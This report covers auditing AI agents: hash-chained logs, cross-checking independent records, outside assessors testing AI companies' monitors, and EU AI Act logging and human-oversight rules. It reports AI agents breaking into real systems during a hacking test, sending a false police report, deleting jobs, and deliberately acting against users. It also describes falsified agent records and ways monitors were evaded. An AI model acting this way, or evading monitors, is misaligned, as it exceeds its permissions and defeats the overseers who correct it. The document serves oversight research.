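A company that deposits only a hash of its log with an outsider still controls the evidence. The hash can prove that a particular log existed, but nobody can use it to recover the log if the company loses or deletes the original. An outside custodian should therefore also hold a copy of the log, although it may contain private messages or trade secrets.

The Flight Recorder encrypts each entry with its own key, so the company can let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand without opening the others. The system in *aiAuthZ* can make old private content unreadable while keeping the hashes, and it logs the removal. An auditor can then still check the chain of hashes, but not the removed text.

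How separate the custodian has to be depends on whose conduct is in question. If the concern is that an agent might alter its own record, a server run by another team in the same company may be enough. It isn't enough in a dispute about the company itself, because anyone who relies on such a log still has to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes.

### What to record about the supervisor

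The supervisor's decisions need the same protection as the agent's actions. For the billing agent's 412th action, the log should contain the following:

| Item | What to record for the deletion | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The supervisor's model and settings | Whether a later model might have decided differently |
| Instructions | The full text in force at the time | Whether the supervisor was following the company's policy |
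| Input | The exact messages, commands and results it received | Whether it lacked a fact or misjudged the facts it had |
| Verdict | Allowed, refused or passed to a person, with the time | Whether the agent waited for the decision |
| Rule applied | The text and version of the rule on deletions | Whether the verdict fits the rule |
| Human decision | Who decided, when, what they saw and which folder they approved | Whether the approval covered this deletion |

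Most of these items also appear in the Flight Recorder's entries, which include each safeguard's verdict, the policy version, and the question shown to the person who approved the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend using a cryptographic signature to tie the approval to the specific action. They leave out the model's chain of thought, partly for privacy and partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it. A company may still want to keep any written reasons a supervisor gives with the verdict, as claims for reviewers to test.

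A log also needs to include the details of each action. Zhao and colleagues point out in their paper on auditable claims that one draft standard for agents' identities requires a log to include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. Under a similar rule, the billing log could show that an agent deleted a folder but not which one.

The software that consults the supervisor should write these entries, for approvals as well as refusals, and the supervisor should not be able to change them. If the supervisor crashes or refuses to answer, the log will still show that the company asked for a verdict and didn't get one.

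Few people need to read the whole record. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving different readers different views of it. An auditor needs the policy versions and past decisions. Someone whose booking an agent cancelled may need only that one action, the authority behind it, the responsible organisation's name and a way to have the action corrected.

### A sealed record can still be false

A hash chain protects whatever the log contains, even if the record was false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Hearsay* (2026) with a coding agent whose harness kept a hash chain over its own record. They made the harness leave out a model reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28.

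Records can also be incomplete without any attempt to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one command at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the message and did not record the message or the rejection. For this and one similar reason, 19 of 28 records from one set of runs lacked commands that the model had sent. Each of those records looked complete.

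Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to judge whether each record was intact. One model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the untouched records. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the untouched records. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

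The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log that only allowed additions, but an outsider still had to trust the software that wrote it. The other thirteen had no such log.

### Comparing two records

A second record made by a different system can reveal both missing and false entries. An auditor can go through the deletions in the storage system's log and find any that the billing agent's log omits. The auditor can also look up each of the agent's logged deletions in the storage log, because a deletion that appears only in the agent's log may never have happened. Auditors call this second check a test of "occurrence".

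Dai and colleagues automated this kind of comparison. They recorded every message between the harness and the model, the programs the harness started, and the files it changed. Ordinary software then compared this record with the harness's own, in both directions.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the rules before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented entries raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. The check for missing entries flagged 15 of those records because SWE-agent had actually dropped commands. An earlier test is less impressive because, although the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, it also flagged 37 of 115 untouched records until the researchers added exceptions after seeing the results.

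They also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add false passages that the comparison would miss. The model succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts. A stricter version of the rules caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 untouched records from one harness.

It also matters where the second system makes its record. In another test, the harness wrote a false test result in its own record and gave the model the same result, so the copy of the messages between them contained it too. The record of how the test program ended exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred.

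The second record needed between 1.08 and 2.78 times as much storage as the records it was used to check, depending on how the researchers stored it. They tested only five harnesses, on tasks of at most seven minutes, and assumed that whoever ran the second system was honest. They partly checked this assumption against the model provider's own copies of 708 exchanges, all of which matched the second record exactly. A company that runs agents on its own models has no outside copies to compare, since it is also the provider.

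A mismatch doesn't show which record is wrong. If the storage log has lost an hour of entries, an honest agent's log will appear to contain invented deletions. Zhao and colleagues would call the affected claims undecidable and report the lost log as a separate fault. Two matching records also can't reveal an action that bypassed both systems. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest hardware that could prove that an agent's gateway, the software its actions are supposed to pass through, is running approved, unmodified code. This would make a bypass harder, but they haven't built it.

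Even a perfect match does not show that the supervisor's verdict was right. The backup system's log may show whether another copy of the deleted folder existed, but there may be no log showing whether the engineer wanted the folder deleted.

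## Outside assessors who test the monitors

AI companies keep their agents' transcripts and their monitors' results private, so outsiders, including customers and regulators, mostly have to rely on the companies' own descriptions. Outside assessors can test those descriptions if a company gives them enough access and lets them publish what they find. Anthropic's monitoring is a good case because METR has examined it more than once and under different terms.

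### How Anthropic reviews its own agents

The research organisation GovAI explains in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that Anthropic uses offline monitoring to check how its staff use agents. A separate AI model reads the transcripts afterwards, and people review what it flags. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers measures that work beforehand, such as isolated environments and classifiers that block actions.

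According to Diario TI, the monitors are weaker models than the agents they watch. A weaker model costs less to run and is probably less able to deceive its developer, but it may not understand what a smarter agent is doing. Another monitor searches the training data for reward hacking. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against that monitor, because that could teach them to evade it.

Anthropic also says that most high-risk internal use happens where its monitors operate, but it doesn't publish a percentage. For some of the remaining traffic, it reviewed only a 0.2% sample. A security review of the report on the blog rud.is (2026) notes that all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating happened in this thinly sampled traffic. In those incidents, Claude models taking a hacking test broke into real organisations' systems. The test's instructions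 described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

### What a 0.2% sample can find

If Anthropic picks transcripts at random, each one has a 99.8% chance of being left out. The chance that the sample includes at least one of n bad transcripts is therefore:

1 − 0.998ⁿ

For 100 bad transcripts, this gives about 18%. It takes 347 for an even chance and 1,497 for a 95% chance. The monitor must then recognise the bad transcript it has been given, which lowers the odds further:

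| Bad transcripts | Chance that the monitor examines at least one | Chance that it flags at least one, with 80% recall | Chance that it flags at least one, with 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 18% | 15% | 10% |
| 347 | 50% | 43% | 29% |
| 1,497 | 95% | 91% | 78% |

Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July. If each took up a single transcript, the first row applies, and the sample had almost no chance of including any of them. An incident spread over several transcripts would have been only slightly more likely to appear in the sample.

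A sample this small, like random spot checks by people, can measure a common problem but will usually miss a break-in that happens three times a year. A company can improve its chances of catching one by sampling risky work more heavily. For example, if hacking tests made up 1% of the traffic, a monitor could read all of them and skip almost everything else.

At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had expanded offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its most advanced agents. It had also added a classifier to its riskier training environments, with changes meant to avoid rewarding a model for evading the classifier. Anthropic again gave no percentage, so outsiders can't tell how much internal use the monitoring still leaves out.

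### A gap that turned up before METR read anything

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for earlier break-ins. AI agents first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and they found the three incidents. But the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

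Because Anthropic had to give METR a complete set of records, it checked whether its own set was complete, which the AI agents had not done in their search. METR's involvement therefore exposed a gap in coverage before METR had read the missing transcripts.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

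The search found all four incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about one time in four. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search, and a Claude model was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models. To better estimate what the search misses, someone could hide a few dozen realistic break-ins among the transcripts without telling the people who run the search.

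### Low risk, but for which reason?

David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks in February and March testing part of Anthropic's monitoring for weaknesses. He found several that Anthropic hadn't known about, including ways to avoid or mislead the monitors, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

METR's next examination was less thorough. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, but they couldn't check the evidence against transcripts or system logs. According to Diario TI, they agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to the safeguards. They pointed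 to areas with reduced coverage, monitoring that could easily be turned off, and human reviewers who were days behind.

Anthropic gives weight to both reasons. In its report, it argues from eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Other claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned. Anthropic also claims that safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does. So Anthropic and METR agree about the level of risk but differ over how much the safeguards account for it.

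If the risk is low because a model can't do much harm unnoticed, the developer has to make the argument again for each more capable model. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that these capabilities could change suddenly as models grow.

In a more thorough assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found a low risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An accompanying METR report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the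 figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. If that continues, Anthropic will soon need safeguards strong enough to support more of the argument that the risk is low.

### What an assessor would have to establish

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it wants developers to make specific claims about safety that outsiders can try to verify or falsify. "Our monitoring works" is too vague for an assessor to confirm or refute. In November, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposed six specific claims about monitors. Marius Hobbhahn is chief executive of Apollo, which sells a monitor called Watcher. Apollo therefore has a commercial interest in how companies judge monitoring, although the six claims don't favour any product.

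The six claims are meant to establish whether anyone would notice an agent undermining its monitor, and whether the company would properly disclose the incident. They leave out barriers that limit the damage. The first three concern coverage, capability and trust.

The coverage claim is that monitors operate in every setting where the company uses its models internally, so one substantial setting without a monitor would refute it. To support the claim, an assessor needs a list of those settings from a source other than the monitoring team. The computers that run the models could supply one, because they process every request. If they handled 500 million requests in a month and the monitors have records of 450 million, 10% of the requests are missing from the monitors' records.

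The claim also needs a definition of how much reading counts as monitoring. In Anthropic's thinly sampled traffic, software read one transcript in 500. Under a loose definition, the traffic in which the break-ins happened would count as monitored.

Anthropic has also had a gap that its monitoring records could not have revealed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the filters on these chats and the logging of anything the filters flagged. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what it had missed. Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. The case concerned chats and dangerous biology, but an assessor who relies on an agent monitor's own log could miss the same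 kind of gap.

The capability claim is that monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which an AI system runs inside the company without permission. Since real cases are rare, the evidence must come mainly from staged ones. Suppose assessors stage 59 different cases without warning the people who respond to alerts, and the monitors flag all 59. A standard calculation then gives 95% confidence that the monitors would catch at least 95% of similar cases. A single miss would disprove the claim that monitors always detect such deployments, but a weaker claim, such as that they detect nine in ten, might still hold.

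Staged cases can be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the company used them to tune its monitors, so the assessors should design the cases themselves. They also need to know the monitors' false-positive rate on ordinary work.

The trust claim is that the monitors themselves are trusted. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may share the goals or blind spots of the agents it watches. An assessor could insert the same misbehaviour into transcripts from several model families and compare how often the monitor flags each. If it flags its own family noticeably less often, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Equal treatment would be weaker evidence for it, because a monitor that recognised the test could behave well only during the test. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts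 the monitor cleared.

A more capable monitor can be harder to trust. Anthropic's weaker monitors are easier to trust but may miss more, while OpenAI found that its monitors caught more when it built them on a stronger model. An assessor who examined only a monitor's capability or only its trustworthiness could approve one that fails on the other.

An assessor can check whether a company notices and discloses incidents in time by establishing when each serious incident happened, when a monitor flagged it, when a person read the alert and when the company told anyone affected. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed several kinds of unintended actions by its models. Diario TI, citing The Hacker News, says one of them was a false report that a model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The delay is strong evidence that detection in that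 setting was not prompt, although Anthropic published the case within two weeks of finding it.

A set of dates can't reveal incidents that staff knew about but never recorded. An assessor is more likely to hear about those from employees. rud.is describes a case from Anthropic's report in which an agent deleted computing jobs for an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by offline monitoring, so testing the monitors would not have uncovered it.

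The claims about monitors also support claims about the models. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four things a developer should be able to say about a model. One is that the model never tried to subvert its developers during internal use. A lack of alerts supports this only if the monitors covered the model's work and could have recognised an attempt.

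### The access METR asks for

Outside assessors used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks come from models that companies use internally long before release. These risks also depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can examine by sending questions to a finished model.

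In February, METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from misaligned agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says each company provided its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought. The report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

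After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for companies to keep track of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access this would take. Applied to the billing agent's deletion, each kind of access would help with a different question:

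| Access | What an investigator could find out about the deletion |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, or the environment in which the agent worked | What the agent knew and did before it deleted the folder |
| The ability to run the same model | Whether it deletes the folder again in similar situations, or does something worse |
| Interviews with staff | What people knew, and what they thought the agent was allowed to do |
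| AI searches of the training data | How often the model did similar things in training |
| Training without selected parts of the data | Whether those parts caused the behaviour |

METR considers the last of these helpful for especially thorough investigations, but it is the most expensive because it requires retraining at least part of a model. METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

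On 14 October 2026, METR published its approach to risk assessment, including what readers should be told about redactions. For its November review, METR obtained terms that let it say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. The Hugging Face inquiry had a similar protection.

METR has also proposed an alignment assessment that would survey many kinds of misbehaviour in a developer's models, and OpenAI has agreed to a narrower version. OpenAI's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, limit the first phase to the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, query versions of the model saved during training, and read transcripts and monitoring records. It can look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed, so the work could produce some of the evidence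 about recall that OpenAI hasn't published.

### Outsiders inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works within an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised in September to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. It also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

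Continuous access matters especially for monitors because companies keep changing them. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found weaknesses that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed everything that affected the safeguards it uses in practice, but the two organisations haven't verified this. An assessor who still had access could have repeated the tests to check the fixes.

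On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning. METR will examine the training run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with another eight weeks planned for early 2027. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will help monitor and correct training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

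Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI must approve in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx argues that employees help assessors find their blind spots, and an employee who wants to report a problem may well keep quiet if management has to be told first.

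OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and they can ask OpenAI to confirm in writing something they learned informally. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, criticized the arrangement. According to thezvi, they said it makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants.

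These objections matter more for some questions than for others. METR can look for misbehaviour in a training run without reading Slack, because the evidence is in the transcripts. But an assessor who wants to know whether staff ignored an alert needs their messages and their accounts of what happened. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second, broader test of the monitors but have not yet agreed on its scope.

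### Who pays and who may publish

According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, and by that standard Accenture is a poor choice.

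Assessors who refuse payment avoid one source of pressure, but they still need access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on. METR's investigators admitted after the Hugging Face inquiry that worry about future access had influenced them.

The terms for publication changed a good deal during 2026:

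| Assessment | What the company could withhold from the public | What the assessors could say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research test OpenAI's monitors, July to August | Sensitive information; by agreement, only a broad summary of the 61-page report appeared | They couldn't disclose the redactions |
| METR reviews Anthropic's account of misalignment, October | Any part of the review, or all of it | METR reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
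| METR reviews Anthropic's account of automated research, November | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo assesses OpenAI's models, agreed in November | Confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions | How the redactions affect the conclusions |

In October, METR made small changes to the wording and method of its review after Anthropic commented on it, but didn't change any conclusion. In Apollo's case, OpenAI has promised not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

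Companies have understandable reasons for such limits. The Straits Times reports that they worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites security risks and technical obstacles as well as the protection of intellectual property. According to rud.is, Anthropic omitted specific weaknesses in its monitoring from its public report, partly to keep them out of future training data. That is a good reason, since a model that learned about them might exploit them.

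But the same reasons can justify withholding almost any evidence about monitoring, because describing what a monitor misses also shows how to avoid it. A company can publish recall, coverage and response times without describing any weakness, and assessors can confirm those figures from the private records. Where the details have to stay secret, readers at least need to know how much of the conclusion depends on them. METR's November report on the speed of AI research at Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, says that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed the report's conclusions about risk. Readers then know that they are relying on METR's judgment and can decide whether to trust it.

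All of these assessments depend on a company's consent. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary, and it includes a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Some US states are going further. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, and California provides for a register of auditors. A legal duty can stop a company from refusing an audit. To show whether the monitors work, the auditor would also need the right to stage its own test cases and to publish how many the monitors missed.

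## European law on logs and human oversight

The European Union's 2024 AI Act will require some companies to keep logs of what their AI systems do and to assign competent people to oversee those systems. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act's articles on logs and oversight don't mention agents or AI supervisors, so companies have to work out how the rules apply to them.

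### Which agents count as high-risk

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Act has no legal category for agents. Most agents count as AI systems, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment and critical infrastructure.

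The coding agent that moved the billing program probably isn't high-risk. Nannini and colleagues don't class coding agents as high-risk, though they name other rules that apply to such agents. An agent that screens CVs and ranks applicants is high-risk because Annex III covers recruitment.

Some systems in the listed areas are exempt from the high-risk rules because they pose no significant risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, includes the conditions. One exception is for narrow procedural tasks, which might cover an agent that only finds a free hour for an interview. No exception covers systems that profile people, such as an agent that ranks applicants. In EU law, profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they would do a job.

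The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market or goes into use. The exemption probably covers much of the training and testing in which AI companies' own agents have misbehaved.

The high-risk duties were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the Annex III areas, such as recruitment agents, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements that weren't ready in time.

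### What the system has to record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act (online copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may become a risk or change substantially, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use.

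The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The article has no such list for recruitment systems, so one provider might decide that every approval by an AI supervisor is a relevant event, while another might record only the refusals.

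Article 12 does not require that someone outside the company keep the log, or that later changes to it be detectable. A log can therefore satisfy the article without being an independent record.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise. Providers must keep the technical documentation available for ten years. Eight months after a job applicant is rejected, an investigator might therefore find a full description of the system but no record of what it did with that application. But six months is only a minimum, and the period must suit the system's purpose. A regulator could argue that recruitment logs should be kept for as long as applicants can bring a discrimination claim.

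### What people have to be able to do

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online edition of the Act, lists what the system must enable those people to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
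- remain aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias);
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation;
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26*, from the same edition, covers the deployer, which in recruitment is usually the employer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

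*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies often present an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart can show who is responsible for a system, but not whether that person can stop it or has ever done so. IAPP recommends specifying who the reviewer is, which decisions they may make, when they must step in and how to escalate a problem. It also recommends keeping a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

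### A recruitment fleet with one human reviewer

Suppose a retailer receives 20,000 job applications a month. Its agents read each CV, score it, and either reject the applicant by email or offer an interview. An AI supervisor checks every decision before it takes effect and passes 200 a month (1%) to a recruiter. At 15 minutes each, these take 50 hours a month, which one person can manage. The other 19,800 decisions take effect with only the AI supervisor's approval.

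The recruiter's position is very different in the two groups:

| What the recruiter must be able to do | The 200 decisions passed on | The 19,800 other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Read each case, though the selection may not be typical | Study random samples and statistics, if the retailer provides them |
| Interpret the output | Compare the score with the CV and the job's requirements | Do the same later, if the log contains all three |
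| Override or reverse it | Change the decision before the email goes out | Reopen the application, if someone notices the mistake while the job is still vacant |
| Stop the system | Halt the whole fleet | Halt the whole fleet |

A stop button covers all 20,000 decisions, provided it works independently of the supervisor. A safe halt would leave undecided applications waiting and no half-finished batch of rejection emails in the queue. But the recruiter also needs a reason to press the button, and may not find one in the 200 cases.

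Suppose 600 of the applicants have taken a career break, for example to look after a child. The agents normally reject 90% of applicants, so 60 of these 600 would get an interview. However, the agents misread some of the breaks as a lack of experience and reject 30 of the 60. Each rejection looks plausible by itself, so the supervisor passes these cases on to the recruiter no more often than others. The recruiter has only about a one in four chance of seeing any of the 30 that month, and one case would hardly reveal a pattern.

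The full log could reveal it. The agents rejected 95% of applicants with career breaks and 90% of the others. With 600 people in the smaller group, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It might still have an innocent explanation, such as the kinds of jobs these applicants chose, so someone would have to read some of the files. Ordinary software can calculate the rejection rates, but only if the retailer has kept the CVs and decisions for every applicant, including the 99% whom no person reviewed.

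An investigator reconstructing one of those decisions would need the CV, the job's requirements, and the same kinds of records as for the billing agent's deletion. If the log, like Claude Code's standard record of approvals, had no field for the supervisor's verdict, the investigator could tell that the agent rejected someone, but not whether the supervisor had examined the decision.

The supervisor may fall under the same rules as the agents. If it can block a rejection, it influences who gets a job, so a regulator could treat it as part of the high-risk system or as a high-risk system of its own. The recruiter would then also need to understand the supervisor's limits and be able to override it. That would be difficult if the supplier wouldn't reveal how often the supervisor misses bad decisions.

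### A tool for the overseer, or a filter in the way

Article 14 gives some support to a company that wants to rely on an AI supervisor. Oversight may involve "appropriate human-machine interface tools", and the measures should fit the system's risks and autonomy. Software that finds unusual cases helps a person detect anomalies, which is one of the article's aims. The rules on identifying people at a distance require two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 14 has no equivalent for recruitment, which suggests that it doesn't require a person to approve every rejection.

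*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the Commission's discussion site Futurium, argues for this kind of arrangement. Posts there express their authors' views, not the Commission's. The post proposes that software decide whether to permit each consequential action, deny it or send it to a person, and record the reason. The software would also estimate how uncertain each risk score is. A score of 0.4 with a likely range of 0.15 to 0.85 is a better reason to involve a person than the same score with a range of 0.35 to 0.45.

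Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post in its comments and promotes an open-source tool of this type, compares the approach to a bank's fraud checks, in which software scores every payment and people examine a small fraction. The comparison helps explain the workload, but a bank can learn that its software missed a fraud because a customer who finds money missing will probably complain. Recruiters mostly lack this kind of correction, since a rejected applicant seldom knows whether the decision was wrong.

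The wording also supports the opposite reading, because it requires that people be able to oversee the high-risk system itself and override its output "in any particular situation". A recruiter who sees only the cases the supervisor selects can't override decisions in the others. On this reading, a person at the retailer oversees only 200 cases, while an AI system oversees the fleet.

Another commenter, Remy Wehrung, applies the objection about unaudited layers to the law. He warns that companies could end up "proving compliance through systems they are not allowed to verify," and wants such tools to be open to inspection and preferably open source. Sirkkavaara agrees about closed products and says the answer is to publish the supervisor's code. This would let the retailer examine the rules and thresholds, but if the supervisor relies on a language model, the retailer would still have to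 test how many bad decisions the supervisor misses.

Wehrung also argues that companies should have to justify the powers they give an agent. The retailer's agents could be allowed to rank applicants and draft rejections but not send them. A recruiter could then review groups of similar rejections before any took effect. This would take more time but make the rejections much easier to reverse.

Under either reading, the AI supervisor can't be the overseer. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign that job to people, so a fully automatic arrangement wouldn't comply, however accurate it was. The more plausible view is that a supervisor can be one of the tools those people use, if they can also see cases it doesn't pass on. The recruiter would need to be able to open any of the 20,000 files, review random samples of approved decisions, see comparisons across the whole log and change what the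 supervisor passes on. A recruiter who could see only a queue of 200 cases would have a weak claim to be overseeing the fleet effectively.

Nannini and colleagues note that recruitment agents also raise issues under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect people. An arrangement that the AI Act allows could therefore still be unlawful for the 19,800 applicants whose cases no person considered.

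### What is still unsettled

The AI Act requires that logs exist, that people be able to intervene, and that deployers give those people enough training and authority. It does not specify what share of an agent fleet's decisions a person must see or how accurate an AI supervisor must be.

Technical standards may supply some of this detail. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues described it as a working draft with confidential contents that hadn't yet reached public consultation. The bodies aimed to finish the standards by the end of 2026. Nannini and colleagues therefore infer from the Act itself what the standard will have to cover. This is reasonable, but it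 can't show what the final text will require of an AI supervisor.

They also reported that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents. The Commission's help desk for the Act called its thinking on the subject "only preliminary".

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents at all, since companies deploy agents so that they can work with little human involvement. The Act also assumes that a system stays much the same after its assessment, but an agent's behaviour may change as it accumulates memories or gains new tools. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace such changes. Even if the retailer's log records the model and instructions from March, it may not explain a decision that also depended on what the agent had stored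 since.

### Asking for one complete case

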